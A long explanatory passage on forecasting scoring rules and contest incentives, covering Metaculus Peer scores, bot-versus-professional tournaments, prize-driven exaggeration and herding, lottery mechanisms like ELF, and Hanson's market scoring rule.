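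Experiments that change what a model sees are more useful. Vaticinus Research examined 46 matched pairs of runs from the July 2024 round that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. In all 17 model families, including the price moved forecasts closer to it and improved the Brier score. The models had very little independent judgement for the price to suppress, since the information they added beyond it was almost zero in both conditions (0.0008 nats without the price in the prompt and 0.0028 with it). The experiment shows that seeing the price changed the models' forecasts, but not whether they treated it as evidence or simply repeated it.

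Being closer to the consensus does not always make a forecaster more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus tried to improve a GPT-4.1 bot by adjusting its prompt to bring its forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The new prompt did bring them closer, but in a live tournament of about 350 questions it scored 2.76 points per question, while the old prompt scored 4.71. Metaculus lists several untested explanations, including that the Community Predictions it used were out of date.

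## Being scored against the other forecasters

Many forecasting questions have no market price to use as a reference. Metaculus therefore compares each forecaster with the other people and bots who answered the same question. Its Peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others, times 100.

### The Peer score with three forecasters

Suppose the AI forecasts a 70% chance of the interest rate cut, and two rivals, Bailey and Cory, forecast 60% and 50%. If the bank cuts, the AI's log score is −0.357 and its rivals' scores average −0.602. The AI's Peer score is 100 times the difference, or +24.5.

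| Forecaster | Forecast | Log score if the bank cuts | Peer score | Log score if it does not | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 70% | −0.357 | +24.5 | −1.204 | −39.9 |
| Bailey | 60% | −0.511 | +1.4 | −0.916 | +3.2 |
| Cory | 50% | −0.693 | −25.9 | −0.693 | +36.7 |
| **Sum** | | | **0** | | **0** |

The scores on a question always sum to zero, because one forecaster's lead over another adds to the first's score and takes the same amount from the second's. Bailey gains a little whatever the outcome, because the log score penalises a forecaster on the wrong side more than it rewards one on the right side. A forecast in the middle of the field is therefore fairly safe, which helps explain why the Community Prediction, Metaculus's median forecast, earns a positive Peer score.

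The AI's forecast affects its own log score but not its rivals' average, so the Peer score is a difference score and stays proper. In terms of the AI's belief b,

Expected Peer score = 100 × [average of KL(b‖rival's forecast) − KL(b‖p)].

The AI's expected score is 5.2 points if it reports its belief of 70%, 3.0 if it copies Bailey, and 2.4 if it exaggerates to 80%.

This argument fails if the rivals can see the AI's forecast and respond to it. Suppose the AI believes the probability is 70%, and both rivals start at 60% and move a quarter of the way toward the AI's published forecast. The AI then expects 1.24 points if it reports 70%, but 1.31 if it reports 68%, because the lower report leaves its rivals further from the probability it believes.

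Sharing information lowers the AI's score more than this. If the AI publishes its research and persuades Bailey and Cory to adopt 70%, its expected score falls from 5.2 to zero, although its own forecast is as good as before. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised Metaculus tournaments for discouraging forecasters from sharing information. Two years later Metaculus adopted the Peer score, whose basic idea it credits to Sempere, but that score does not remove the problem. The loss is small in a large field, where persuading one rival barely changes the average. Metaculus separately rewards sharing by giving medals for comments that other users upvote.

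### Even odds and the median as references

The Baseline score uses even odds as its reference. For a yes/no question it is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome).

The AI's 70% earns +48.5 if the bank cuts and −73.7 if it does not, an expected score of +11.9. This reference is easy to beat. About 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve "no", so a forecaster who answered 30% to all of them without reading any would also average +11.9. According to Metaculus, the average Baseline score on yes/no questions was +13 in November 2023. A positive Baseline score is therefore weak evidence of knowledge about the events. Metaculus keeps the score because it wants one that users can reliably raise with time and effort, and it awards Baseline medals for the sum over all questions.

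Until March 2024, Metaculus tournaments used a Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others. The median is much harder to beat than the average competitor. The Community Prediction's average Peer score is 14.8, so a forecaster had to beat the average competitor by roughly 15 points per question to reach a Relative score of zero. Most forecasters had negative Relative scores, and Metaculus found that this demoralised them and discouraged them from entering tournaments, which they could skip without penalty.

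The Relative score also made it awkward to improve the Community Prediction, since any better way of pooling forecasts would have lowered everyone's score. The Peer score does not depend on the pooling method, and its average is zero by construction.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report its belief on the questions it answers, but the forecaster still has to choose which questions to answer. Metaculus gives zero for an unanswered question. An honest forecaster always expects at least zero from answering, because its expected score is the average KL divergence between its belief and the other forecasts, which can't be negative. The expected score is higher when the other forecasts are further from its belief. If the AI believes 70% and everyone else says 68%, it expects 0.1 points. If everyone else says 50%, it expects 8.2 points.

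A forecast that matches the crowd's earns almost nothing, so a forecaster with limited time will answer the questions on which it disagrees with the crowd. Some of this disagreement reflects real information, but an overconfident forecaster also expects its largest gains where it is most mistaken. The platform also loses forecasts that confirm the crowd's view, which are useful to readers.

Forecasters can also earn easy points on questions where the other forecasts are out of date. Suppose everyone forecasts 60% when news arrives that makes the event 97% likely. The first person to notice can expect about 39 points until the others update. This rewards attention to the news more than judgement, and Metaculus wanted a leaderboard that did not reward people for finding stale questions.

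The incentive to pick questions is strongest when the ranking uses an average. Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score and found that the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, but the winners had answered only 30 to 40, still close to the minimum.

Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until every forecaster had at least 40. Someone who averages +60 on five questions gets 7.5, while someone who averages +20 on 40 questions keeps the 20. The rule removes most of the benefit of luck on a few questions. But anyone past the minimum still has a reason to skip questions on which they expect to score below their average. If a forecaster averages +20 over 40 questions and answers one more with an expected score of +5, their expected average falls to 19.6.

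Metaculus considered letting forecasters declare, before their first forecast on a question, that the question would not count toward their average. That would remove the reason not to forecast, but it would also let people choose the questions on which they are ranked.

Tournaments use the sum of Peer scores instead, so any question with a positive expected score is worth answering. Prizes depend on the square of that sum, which creates other incentives. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others, so that one lucky guess does not count several times.

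However, a summed score largely rewards participation. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, for example, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among these, in the bottom half. De Neufville reported that by August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. Part of their advantage may be that they can answer every question and update their forecasts at any hour.

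The Peer score adjusts for difficulty, because a hard question lowers everyone's log score, but neither its sum nor its average corrects for the strength of the competition. If only experts answer a question, a good forecast may earn 2 points when it would have earned 10 against a general audience. Fixed effects like those ForecastBench uses would correct for this.

### Time and coverage

Metaculus questions often stay open for months, and forecasters can change their predictions at any time. The usual Peer score averages a forecaster's score over every moment from opening to the scheduled close, counting zero for the time before their first prediction. Coverage is the share of the question's open period during which the forecaster had an active prediction. Time-averaging rewards people for predicting early and for updating when circumstances change.

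When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts a score of zero for the time left until the scheduled close. Suppose a question is open for ten weeks, and the event has an even chance of happening in the first week and no chance after that. If Metaculus instead averaged scores only up to the resolution, the first week's forecast would count in full if the event happened but for only a tenth if it did not, so the best forecast that week would be 91% instead of 50%. Counting zero for the remaining time makes the first week's weight a tenth either way.

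Time-averaging initially meant that joining a question late could lower the average score used for medals. Suppose a forecaster averaging +20 on 40 questions joins another halfway through and does equally well from then on. The new question adds a score of only +10, because the forecaster gets zero for the half they missed, and the plain average falls to 19.8. Metaculus's *Medals FAQ* describes the current formula, which divides the sum of Peer scores by the sum of coverages and treats any total coverage below 30 as 30. Under this formula, the forecaster's average stays at 20.

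The new formula no longer discourages people from joining late, but it makes stale questions more attractive. Someone who finds the question stuck at 60% with a tenth of its life left earns about 3.9 points for 0.1 of coverage, the same rate as 39 points for full coverage of a question. It would take 300 such questions to reach a total coverage of 30 from these alone, but a person who already has that much coverage raises their average with each one.

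Coverage also makes judgement harder to measure, as Metaculus acknowledges, because a forecaster with excellent judgement who forgets to update may score badly. Metaculus has considered scoring only the forecast that stands when 10% of a question's life has passed.

### Hiding the community forecast

Copying the Community Prediction is a more direct way to score well without doing any research. The Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten of Metaculus's site-wide leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, so a person who copied it promptly would do nearly as well. Copying it can be as honest as repeating a market price, but it makes the leaderboard a poor measure of forecasting skill.

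Copied forecasts also make the consensus slower to respond to new information. Suppose five people forecast 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and two better-informed newcomers forecast 90%. A simple median rises from 60% to 70%. If ten others have already copied the original median, the median stays at 60%.

Metaculus's main remedy is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens, usually for two or three days and sometimes for weeks in a tournament. Its 2022 explanation of tournament scoring gives the example of a bot that submits nothing on the two days when the median is hidden and so gets 50% coverage on a four-day question. Staff can also make the hidden period count for half of a question's coverage, however short the period is, so someone who only copies the median gets at most 50% coverage.

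How much this matters depends on the ranking formula. Before March 2024, a forecaster's claim on the prize money was proportional to coverage, so the limit halved a copier's claim. The current formula has no separate coverage term. Copiers miss the points they could have earned while the median was hidden, but if it is hidden for three days of a 90-day question, they can copy it for the other 97% of the time.

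The spot Peer score closes this gap by using only the forecast standing at one time, normally when the Community Prediction becomes visible, so nobody can earn it by copying that prediction. It doesn't reward later updates, though, and forecasters can still copy a betting market that covers the same event.

### Bots that answer few questions

FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for testing AI forecasters, combines several of these remedies. It includes a $50,000 bot tournament that repeats every four months (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each question was open for 90 minutes, which left bots little time to exploit stale forecasts, and Metaculus calculated spot Peer scores at the close. Bots could not see the forecasts of the professionals who answered some of the same questions.

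The ranking used the sum of each bot's scores, so some bots with high averages finished lower because they answered fewer questions. The bot futuresearch answered 51 questions and finished 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st, though both had top-five averages. Metaculus reported the same pattern for the second quarter of 2025, when goodheart_labs and slopcasting had top-five averages but finished 22nd and 24th.

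The sum is a reasonable choice because an average over 51 questions is so uncertain. The top ten bots' averages had confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. If futuresearch's results varied as much from question to question, its interval would be about 20 points wide, enough to include the averages of both a mediocre bot and the best one. The floor used for medals would not have affected either bot, since both answered more than 30 questions.

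However, a summed score depends on reliability as well as accuracy. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question, the same as the second-placed bot, but came fifth because it had answered only 228 questions. Bots can miss questions because of a model provider's outage or a badly formatted answer, so a missing answer does not show that anyone chose the easy questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a bot maker who lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

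A bot sometimes scores better with no forecast than with a bad one. Metaculus's software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's permitted range. If the bot doesn't then submit a valid forecast, it gets zero, the same as the average competitor, instead of the terrible score it would have had.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares AI with the best human forecasters by having ten professionals, selected for their track records, answer about a hundred of the tournament questions. It combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median on yes/no questions, and computes a head-to-head score. This is a Peer score with only two competitors. It equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A negative score means the professionals did better.

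| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6 (estimated from the p-value) |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The improvement between those two seasons is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Wilson reports a further change by summer, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The summer result doesn't show that the bots and professionals performed equally well, because it is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side.

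Changes in the mix of questions explain little of the improvement. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, scoring −32.9. These made up 17 of the 93 questions that quarter but only 9 of 99 the following spring. If the bots had faced the spring mix with their 2025 scores on each type of question, their overall score would have been about −18.7.

The scores depend on who is in each team. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, which prevents it from picking bots that were merely lucky in the comparison itself. In spring 2026 this left out Cassi's system, which came sixth in the full tournament, and brought in two bots from outside the top ten. Metaculus also notes that its selection method for the last quarter of 2024 was quite different from that of the previous quarter, when the team had nine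 bots.

Adding bots to a team improves its score only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Someone could therefore choose a team size to show either that professionals were still well ahead or that the gap had closed.

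The professionals have changed too. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions, and Metaculus suggested in 2025 that practice as a team had made them better. They had two days for each question in spring 2025 and three days a year later. If the professionals were improving, the head-to-head scores understate how much the bots improved.

Metaculus kept a bot running on GPT-4o, and its falling rank gives some idea of how quickly the competition improved. The bot ranked 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 over the next three quarters. Its prompt and model changed only slightly, so most of the fall probably reflects stronger rivals, although ranks also shift when weak entrants drop out. Metaculus's separate leaderboard of AI models partly avoids this problem by fixing GPT-4o's skill at zero.

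Individual results look less favourable to the bots than team results. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, even though the two teams were nearly level. Bots that make different mistakes gain a lot when Metaculus pools their forecasts, while professionals who have already discussed a question may gain less. By the summer, only four professionals ranked above every bot.

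## Prizes for rank and concern for reputation

The Peer score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport if it cares only about its score. Most contests, however, award prizes for finishing at or near the top. A forecaster then does best by maximising its chance of winning, which can mean reporting a forecast far from what it believes.

Suppose two forecasters answer one yes/no question and the lower Brier score wins a prize. One is an AI that thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening and knows its rival will report 90%. If the AI reports 60%, it wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks is 40% likely. If it reports 91%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 60% likely. Reporting 91% hides the AI's disagreement with its rival and worsens its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.34, but the prize depends only on which score is lower.

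If the AI does not know its rival's report, let G be the chance that the rival reports a lower probability than the AI does. If the rival's report tells the AI nothing about the outcome, the AI's chance of winning is

bG + (1 − b)(1 − G).

When the AI thinks an event is more than 50% likely, its chance of winning rises with the chance that its report is higher than its rival's, so it should report a number higher than any the rival might give. Suppose the AI believes the event is 70% likely, and its rival's forecast is equally likely to be above or below that. The AI has a 50% chance of winning if it reports 70%, and a 70% chance if it reports 100%.

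### Caring about both the score and the win

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating each other. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the ones they believe.

A small bonus can be enough to make misreporting worthwhile. Suppose each forecaster earns one dollar minus its Brier score, and the winner gets a bonus. If its rival reports 90%, the AI that believes 60% can raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points by reporting 91%. This costs it 9.6 cents in expectation, so any bonus above about 48 cents makes the misreport worthwhile. If the rival reports 70%, reporting 71% costs only 1.2 cents, and a bonus of about six cents is enough.

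Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the incentive to exaggerate can correct for it, but one who takes the reports at face value will be overconfident too.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no rule that chooses a winner without using chance can always make reporting one's true belief strictly better than any other report. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

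Witkowski and colleagues also give a real example. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to predict American college basketball games. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Contests with many questions

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that when one forecaster is clearly better than the rest, honest forecasting is not always the best way to win a contest, even one with many questions.

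Suppose an AI and a rival forecast ten independent questions, and the lower total Brier score wins. On each question, the AI knows which outcome has a 70% chance, while the rival knows nothing and reports 50%. If the AI gives the likelier outcome a probability of 0.5 + d, it wins when the less likely outcome occurs on a share of questions below (1 − d)/2. That threshold is 40% if the AI honestly reports 70%, and 45% if it reports 60%. Counting a tie as half a win, the AI wins 75% of the time with honest reports and 85% of the time by reporting 60%. With 100 questions, the figures are about 98% and more than 99.9%, so misreporting still helps, but less.

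Reporting 60% lowers the AI's expected lead but makes its score less variable, which helps a forecaster that is already ahead. The prize for winning thus leads the AI to move toward its rival, which is strategic herding. Monroe and colleagues call it hedging. They proved that if the other forecasters stay close to honest, a clear leader can always do better by moving halfway toward them than by reporting honestly, however many questions there are.

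A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive. In a one-question contest, the AI's best strategy is to report certainty. The uninformed rival wins 30% of the time by forecasting 50%, but 40% of the time by choosing 0% or 100% at random.

Evenly matched forecasters have less incentive to misreport. Monroe and colleagues proved that two contestants will report approximately what they believe if both are unsure enough about the outcomes and about each other's skill. Approximate honesty is harder to achieve in long contests, because a difference in skill eventually becomes obvious in the scores.

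### Forecasting a quantity

Prizes also encourage forecasters to report different values when they predict a quantity. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who all think an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If they all report 50, each has a one-third chance of winning the prize for the closest forecast. If one reports 49, that forecaster wins whenever the outcome is below 49.5, almost half the time.

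In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared this incentive with a forecaster's wish to appear well informed. The table applies their model to the earlier inflation example, where the public estimate (2%) is three times as precise as the private signal (3%). The precisions are ν and τ, as before, and the errors in forecasters' signals are independent.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on the private signal | Forecast |
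|---|---|---|
| To appear well informed to people who assume honesty | (τ/(τ + ν))² = 0.06 | 2.06% |
| To be accurate | τ/(τ + ν) = 0.25 | 2.25% |
| To win a prize for the closest forecast | (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν) = 0.43 | 2.43% |

In the contest, a very large number of forecasters report at the same time, and those who are exactly right share the prize. The chance of being right is highest at the honest forecast, and a small move away from it barely lowers that chance. But even a small move away from 2% reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. If every rival were honest in this example, a forecaster would gain by going as far from 2% as possible. This incentive is weaker when rivals also move away from 2%, and at a weight of 0.43 nobody gains by moving further.

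In their model of reputation, Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that neither the forecaster nor the audience knows how talented the forecaster is. After the outcome, the audience infers the forecaster's private signal and judges talent by how close that signal was to the outcome.

A forecaster with a signal of 3% expects inflation of 2.25%. If it reports 2.25%, the audience will infer the signal of 3%, which will probably turn out too high. The forecaster would rather appear to have had a signal of 2.25%, so it reports 2.06%, as an honest forecaster with that signal would.

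The deception fails if the audience expects it. Forecasters then cannot credibly convey their whole signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which forecasters reveal only whether their signal is above or below the public estimate. If ν is 3 and τ is 1, everyone forecasts either 2.23% or 1.77%. These forecasts contain less information than honest ones, though they are not biased toward the consensus.

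The prediction that forecasters will be conservative depends on the assumptions. A forecaster who knows its own ability has a reason to exaggerate, because talented forecasters depart further from the consensus on average. If the audience commits in advance to judging only the size of the error, the forecaster does best to report honestly. In both models, honesty is an equilibrium when there is no public information.

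Marinovic and colleagues combined the two incentives in one model, in which forecasters are honest only when the two exactly cancel.

Exaggeration can even improve a simple average of forecasts, because the average gives too much weight to a public estimate that many people include in their forecasts. In the inflation example, the average of a very large number of honest forecasts has an expected squared error 0.56 times that of the public estimate, compared with 0.32 times for contest forecasts. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* analyses contests in which the closest forecast wins the prize, and Witkowski and colleagues summarise its finding as favouring the competitive crowd. They add that more sophisticated ways of pooling usually beat a simple average and can take advantage of honest reports.

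### Evidence from economists and analysts

Researchers have tested these theories on economists and stock analysts, with mixed results. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, used the fact that an honest forecast should be too high as often as it is too low, wherever the consensus is. Analysts are exaggerating if their forecasts above the consensus are usually too high, and herding if those forecasts are usually too low. The test, which allows for analysts who share information and for industry-wide surprises in earnings, found exaggeration in earnings forecasts.

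Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, reached the opposite conclusion about recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus. They took this to mean that investors recognise that analysts tend to herd, and that a departure from the consensus is therefore more informative. This evidence relies on investors' reactions, so it is less direct than a comparison with outcomes.

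Both results could be right. An analyst's earnings forecast can soon be checked against a published figure, which makes accuracy easy to rank. But a recommendation has no single correct answer and may depend more on reputation.

Studies of career stage also disagree. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in a *Business Week* survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established, which fits the idea that young forecasters protect their reputations by staying near the consensus. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey and contradicted Lamont's results. It suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both findings. The Philadelphia survey doesn't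 publish forecasters' names, but Marinovic and colleagues say that many seem to submit the forecasts they have already prepared for publication, so anonymity may not make them honest.

Bold forecasts can also be more accurate than those that herd, as Clement and Tse found for analysts in research cited by Marinovic and colleagues. Clement and Tse also found that analysts at larger brokerages were bolder, whereas Jegadeesh and Kim found them more likely to herd. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, by Mitchell and Pearce, reports evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

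Marinovic and colleagues estimated their combined model on 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts of US economic growth from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. In a pure contest with the same precisions, the weight would be 0.32.

They conclude that competition was the main incentive, because the estimated weight on reputation was only 0.005. However, in their model the two incentives would cancel at a weight of about 0.013, so the estimate is roughly a third of the way from a pure contest to honest forecasting.

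The 1,318 observations cover only 33 annual outcomes, and forecasters in the same year share the same surprises, so the result is less certain than the sample size suggests. Forecasters who sincerely overrate their own information would also give it too much weight, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot rule out such overconfidence. They also acknowledge that differences in initial beliefs could inflate the estimate.

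### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus pays many forecasters in each tournament, so the incentive to exaggerate is weaker than in a winner-take-all contest. Each forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of its summed Peer scores. A forecaster with a negative sum gets nothing, and since June 2025 Metaculus has paid no prizes below $50. Squaring encourages people to answer every question, because doubling a total quadruples the prize.

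Squaring also rewards risk. For a total S,

Expected S² = (expected S)² + variance of S.

A forecaster can therefore raise its expected prize by making its total score more variable, even if the total does not rise on average. How much this matters depends on the forecaster's skill.

GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament with 5,442 points from 288 questions. Metaculus reports an average of 18.90 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.18 to 22.61. That implies a standard error of about 1.9 points for the average and 543 for the total. The variance of the total is about 0.3 million and the squared total is 29.6 million, so variance accounts for about 1% of the expected square of the total. An average bot has an expected total of zero, because Peer scores sum to zero, so all of its expected square comes from variance.

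The best report on a single question shows what this incentive is worth. Let M be the total a forecaster expects from the other questions, and let A and B be its Peer scores on this question if the event happens and if it does not. If the total is sure to stay positive and the other entrants' prizes are fixed, the expected square is highest when

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × (M + A)/(M + B).

The squared prize always favours exaggeration, because the formula moves the report further from the other forecasts. It raises a report that is above them, since A is then greater than B, and lowers one that is below them. The table gives the best report for an AI that believes the probability is 70% when everyone else says 60%. It assumes that each bot's total has the same standard error as the winner's and includes the rule that a negative total earns nothing.

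| Bot | Expected total | Variance's share of the expected square | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament winner | 5,442 | 1% | 70.2% |
| One point per question better than average | 288 | 78% | 72% |
| Average | 0 | 100% | 73% |

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That is true for the leaders, and even the average bot gains by shifting its forecasts only about three points. But the questions must be independent. If ten of them depend on one election, the winner's best report on those ten is about 72%, while the average bot's is as close to certainty as Metaculus allows. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving correlated questions lower weights.

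The $50 minimum increases the reward for luck. In spring 2026 the squares of the top ten totals added up to about 199 million, so a bot needed at least 446 points to earn $50 from the $50,000 pool. An average bot whose total had the same standard error as the winner's had at most about a one-in-five chance of reaching that.

Metaculus's previous rule, which used Relative scores, rewarded exaggeration far more. A forecaster's claim on the pool was the exponential of its summed scores, multiplied by its coverage. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm in the score, so if the logarithms are natural, each question multiplies the claim by p/m when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it does not, where p is the forecaster's reported probability and m is the median of the other forecasts. If an AI believes 70% and the median is 60%, its expected multiplier is 1.04 if it reports 70% and 1.17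 if it reports 99.9%. Over ten such questions, honest reports multiply the claim by 1.5 on average and reports of 99.9% multiply it by 4.7, although the latter cut the claim by at least three quarters 97% of the time.

### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but use chance to award it. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, turns each forecaster's relative score into a probability of winning. With n forecasters and one question, forecaster i wins with probability

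1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the other forecasters),

where R is one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others'. The probabilities add up to 1, and none can be negative because R lies between 0 and 1.

With two forecasters, the AI's chance of winning the prize is one half plus half the amount by which its Brier score beats its rival's. In the table, the AI again believes 60% and faces a rival at 90%.

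| AI's report | Chance of winning if the lower Brier score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** (the belief) | 40% | **54.5%** |
| 75% | 40% | 53.4% |
| 91% | 60% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 60% | 46.5% |

If the AI reports 60%, its chance of winning the lottery is 42.5% when the event happens and 72.5% when it does not, which averages 54.5% under its own belief. Honesty is best because the chance of winning is now a difference score, in which the AI's report affects only its own R. This holds whether forecasters like or dislike risk, since they all prefer a higher chance of the prize. Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of all the scores would also produce probabilities, but it would encourage misreporting, as dividing by a reference's score does.

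The disadvantage is that the best forecaster often loses. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect bot among the 111 independent bots in the spring 2026 tournament would have had at most a 1.8% chance. Adding questions does not raise this limit if the organiser averages each entrant's winning probabilities across questions and draws one winner.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Forecasters do strictly better by reporting honestly, provided that information about one question would not change their beliefs about another.

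I-ELF can need many questions to pick the better forecaster reliably. Suppose 100 independent questions each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, and the AI says 70% on all of them while its rival says 60%. If both are honest, choosing the forecaster with the lower total Brier score picks the AI about 86% of the time, but I-ELF picks it only about 54% of the time. An organiser therefore has to choose between a rule that ranks honest forecasters well but gives them reasons to be dishonest, and one that encourages honesty but makes the ranking much noisier. For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy chooses the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF.

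Organisers can avoid the lottery by paying everyone. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market in which a client buys a combined forecast for a fixed sum. The operator divides the money among the forecasters according to their accuracy relative to the group in the current and earlier rounds.

### Whether developers tune bots for contests

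Landgraf's entry shows that a contestant can optimise a statistical model for a prize, but there is little public evidence about whether developers of AI forecasting bots do the same. The maker of GreeneiBot2 has published an overview in which the system does several kinds of web research, produces forecasts from a number of model runs, checks that they meet the platform's rules, and then combines the runs. None of the steps described involves predicting rivals' forecasts or moving away from them. Metaculus is relaying the maker's own account, and the code is not public.

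The best open-source bot, nostreambot, finished 11th. By default it takes the median of forecasts from several models, which tends to remove extreme answers. Metaculus also says that bot makers often lack extensive facilities for comparing versions of their bots. Without them, a developer would struggle to measure an advantage as small as the two or three points in the table of squared prizes.

Prize money may not be the main incentive, however. A company that sells forecasts could value first place much more than its share of $50,000, which would bring back the incentives of a winner-take-all contest. In spring 2026 the winner finished only 149 points ahead of Preseen-Atlas, far less than the standard error of either total, so luck could easily have changed the order. A developer who expected to finish somewhat behind the leaders could have improved their chance of coming first by making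 their bot's forecasts bolder. Metaculus has published no evidence that anyone did this.

Prompts could also affect how cautious a bot is. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. A human candidate would have the reputational motive that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. Metaculus's analysis does not separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the rest of the prompt, so it is unclear whether the wording makes the forecasts more conservative.

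Calibration records alone cannot distinguish a bot that exaggerates to win a contest from one whose developer has failed to correct its errors, because both look overconfident. Comparing the forecasts that the same system gives inside and outside a contest, or reading its code, would be more informative.

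## Betting against the reference

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who buys it for 60 cents makes money on average only if the event is more than 60% likely. The market price is therefore the reference in every bet, and a trader who agrees with it can't expect to profit. Whether betting also rewards honest forecasts depends on how the price moves as the trader buys.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

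The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which each trade earns a difference score. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, observed that scoring rules get good probabilities from individuals, while betting markets get a good consensus from groups. His market scoring rule combines them. The market shows one probability, which anyone may change, and whoever changes it receives

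payment = score of the new price − score of the old price.

The old price is the reference q and the new price is the report p. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 per unit of log score and the price is 60%. If the AI that believes 70% moves the price to 70%, it gains $15.42 if the bank cuts rates and loses $28.77 if the bank does not. Its expected gain is $2.16. A trader cannot change the score of the old price, so a trader who bets only once maximizes its expected gain by moving the price to its belief.

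Moving the price from 60% to 70% is equivalent to buying about 44 contracts from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The price rises as the AI buys, so it pays an average of 65 cents per contract.

The sponsor's cost does not grow with the number of traders. If one trader raises the price from 50% to 60% and the AI then raises it to 70%, they earn $18.23 and $15.42 when the bank cuts. Their total, $33.65, is what a single trader would earn for moving the price from 50% to 70%. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), the most a sponsor can lose after opening at even odds is the scale of the payments times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which here is $69.31.

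### Traders who can return

A trader who can bet again later may do better by misleading others first. The first bet then changes the reference for the second. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) studies when this is worthwhile.

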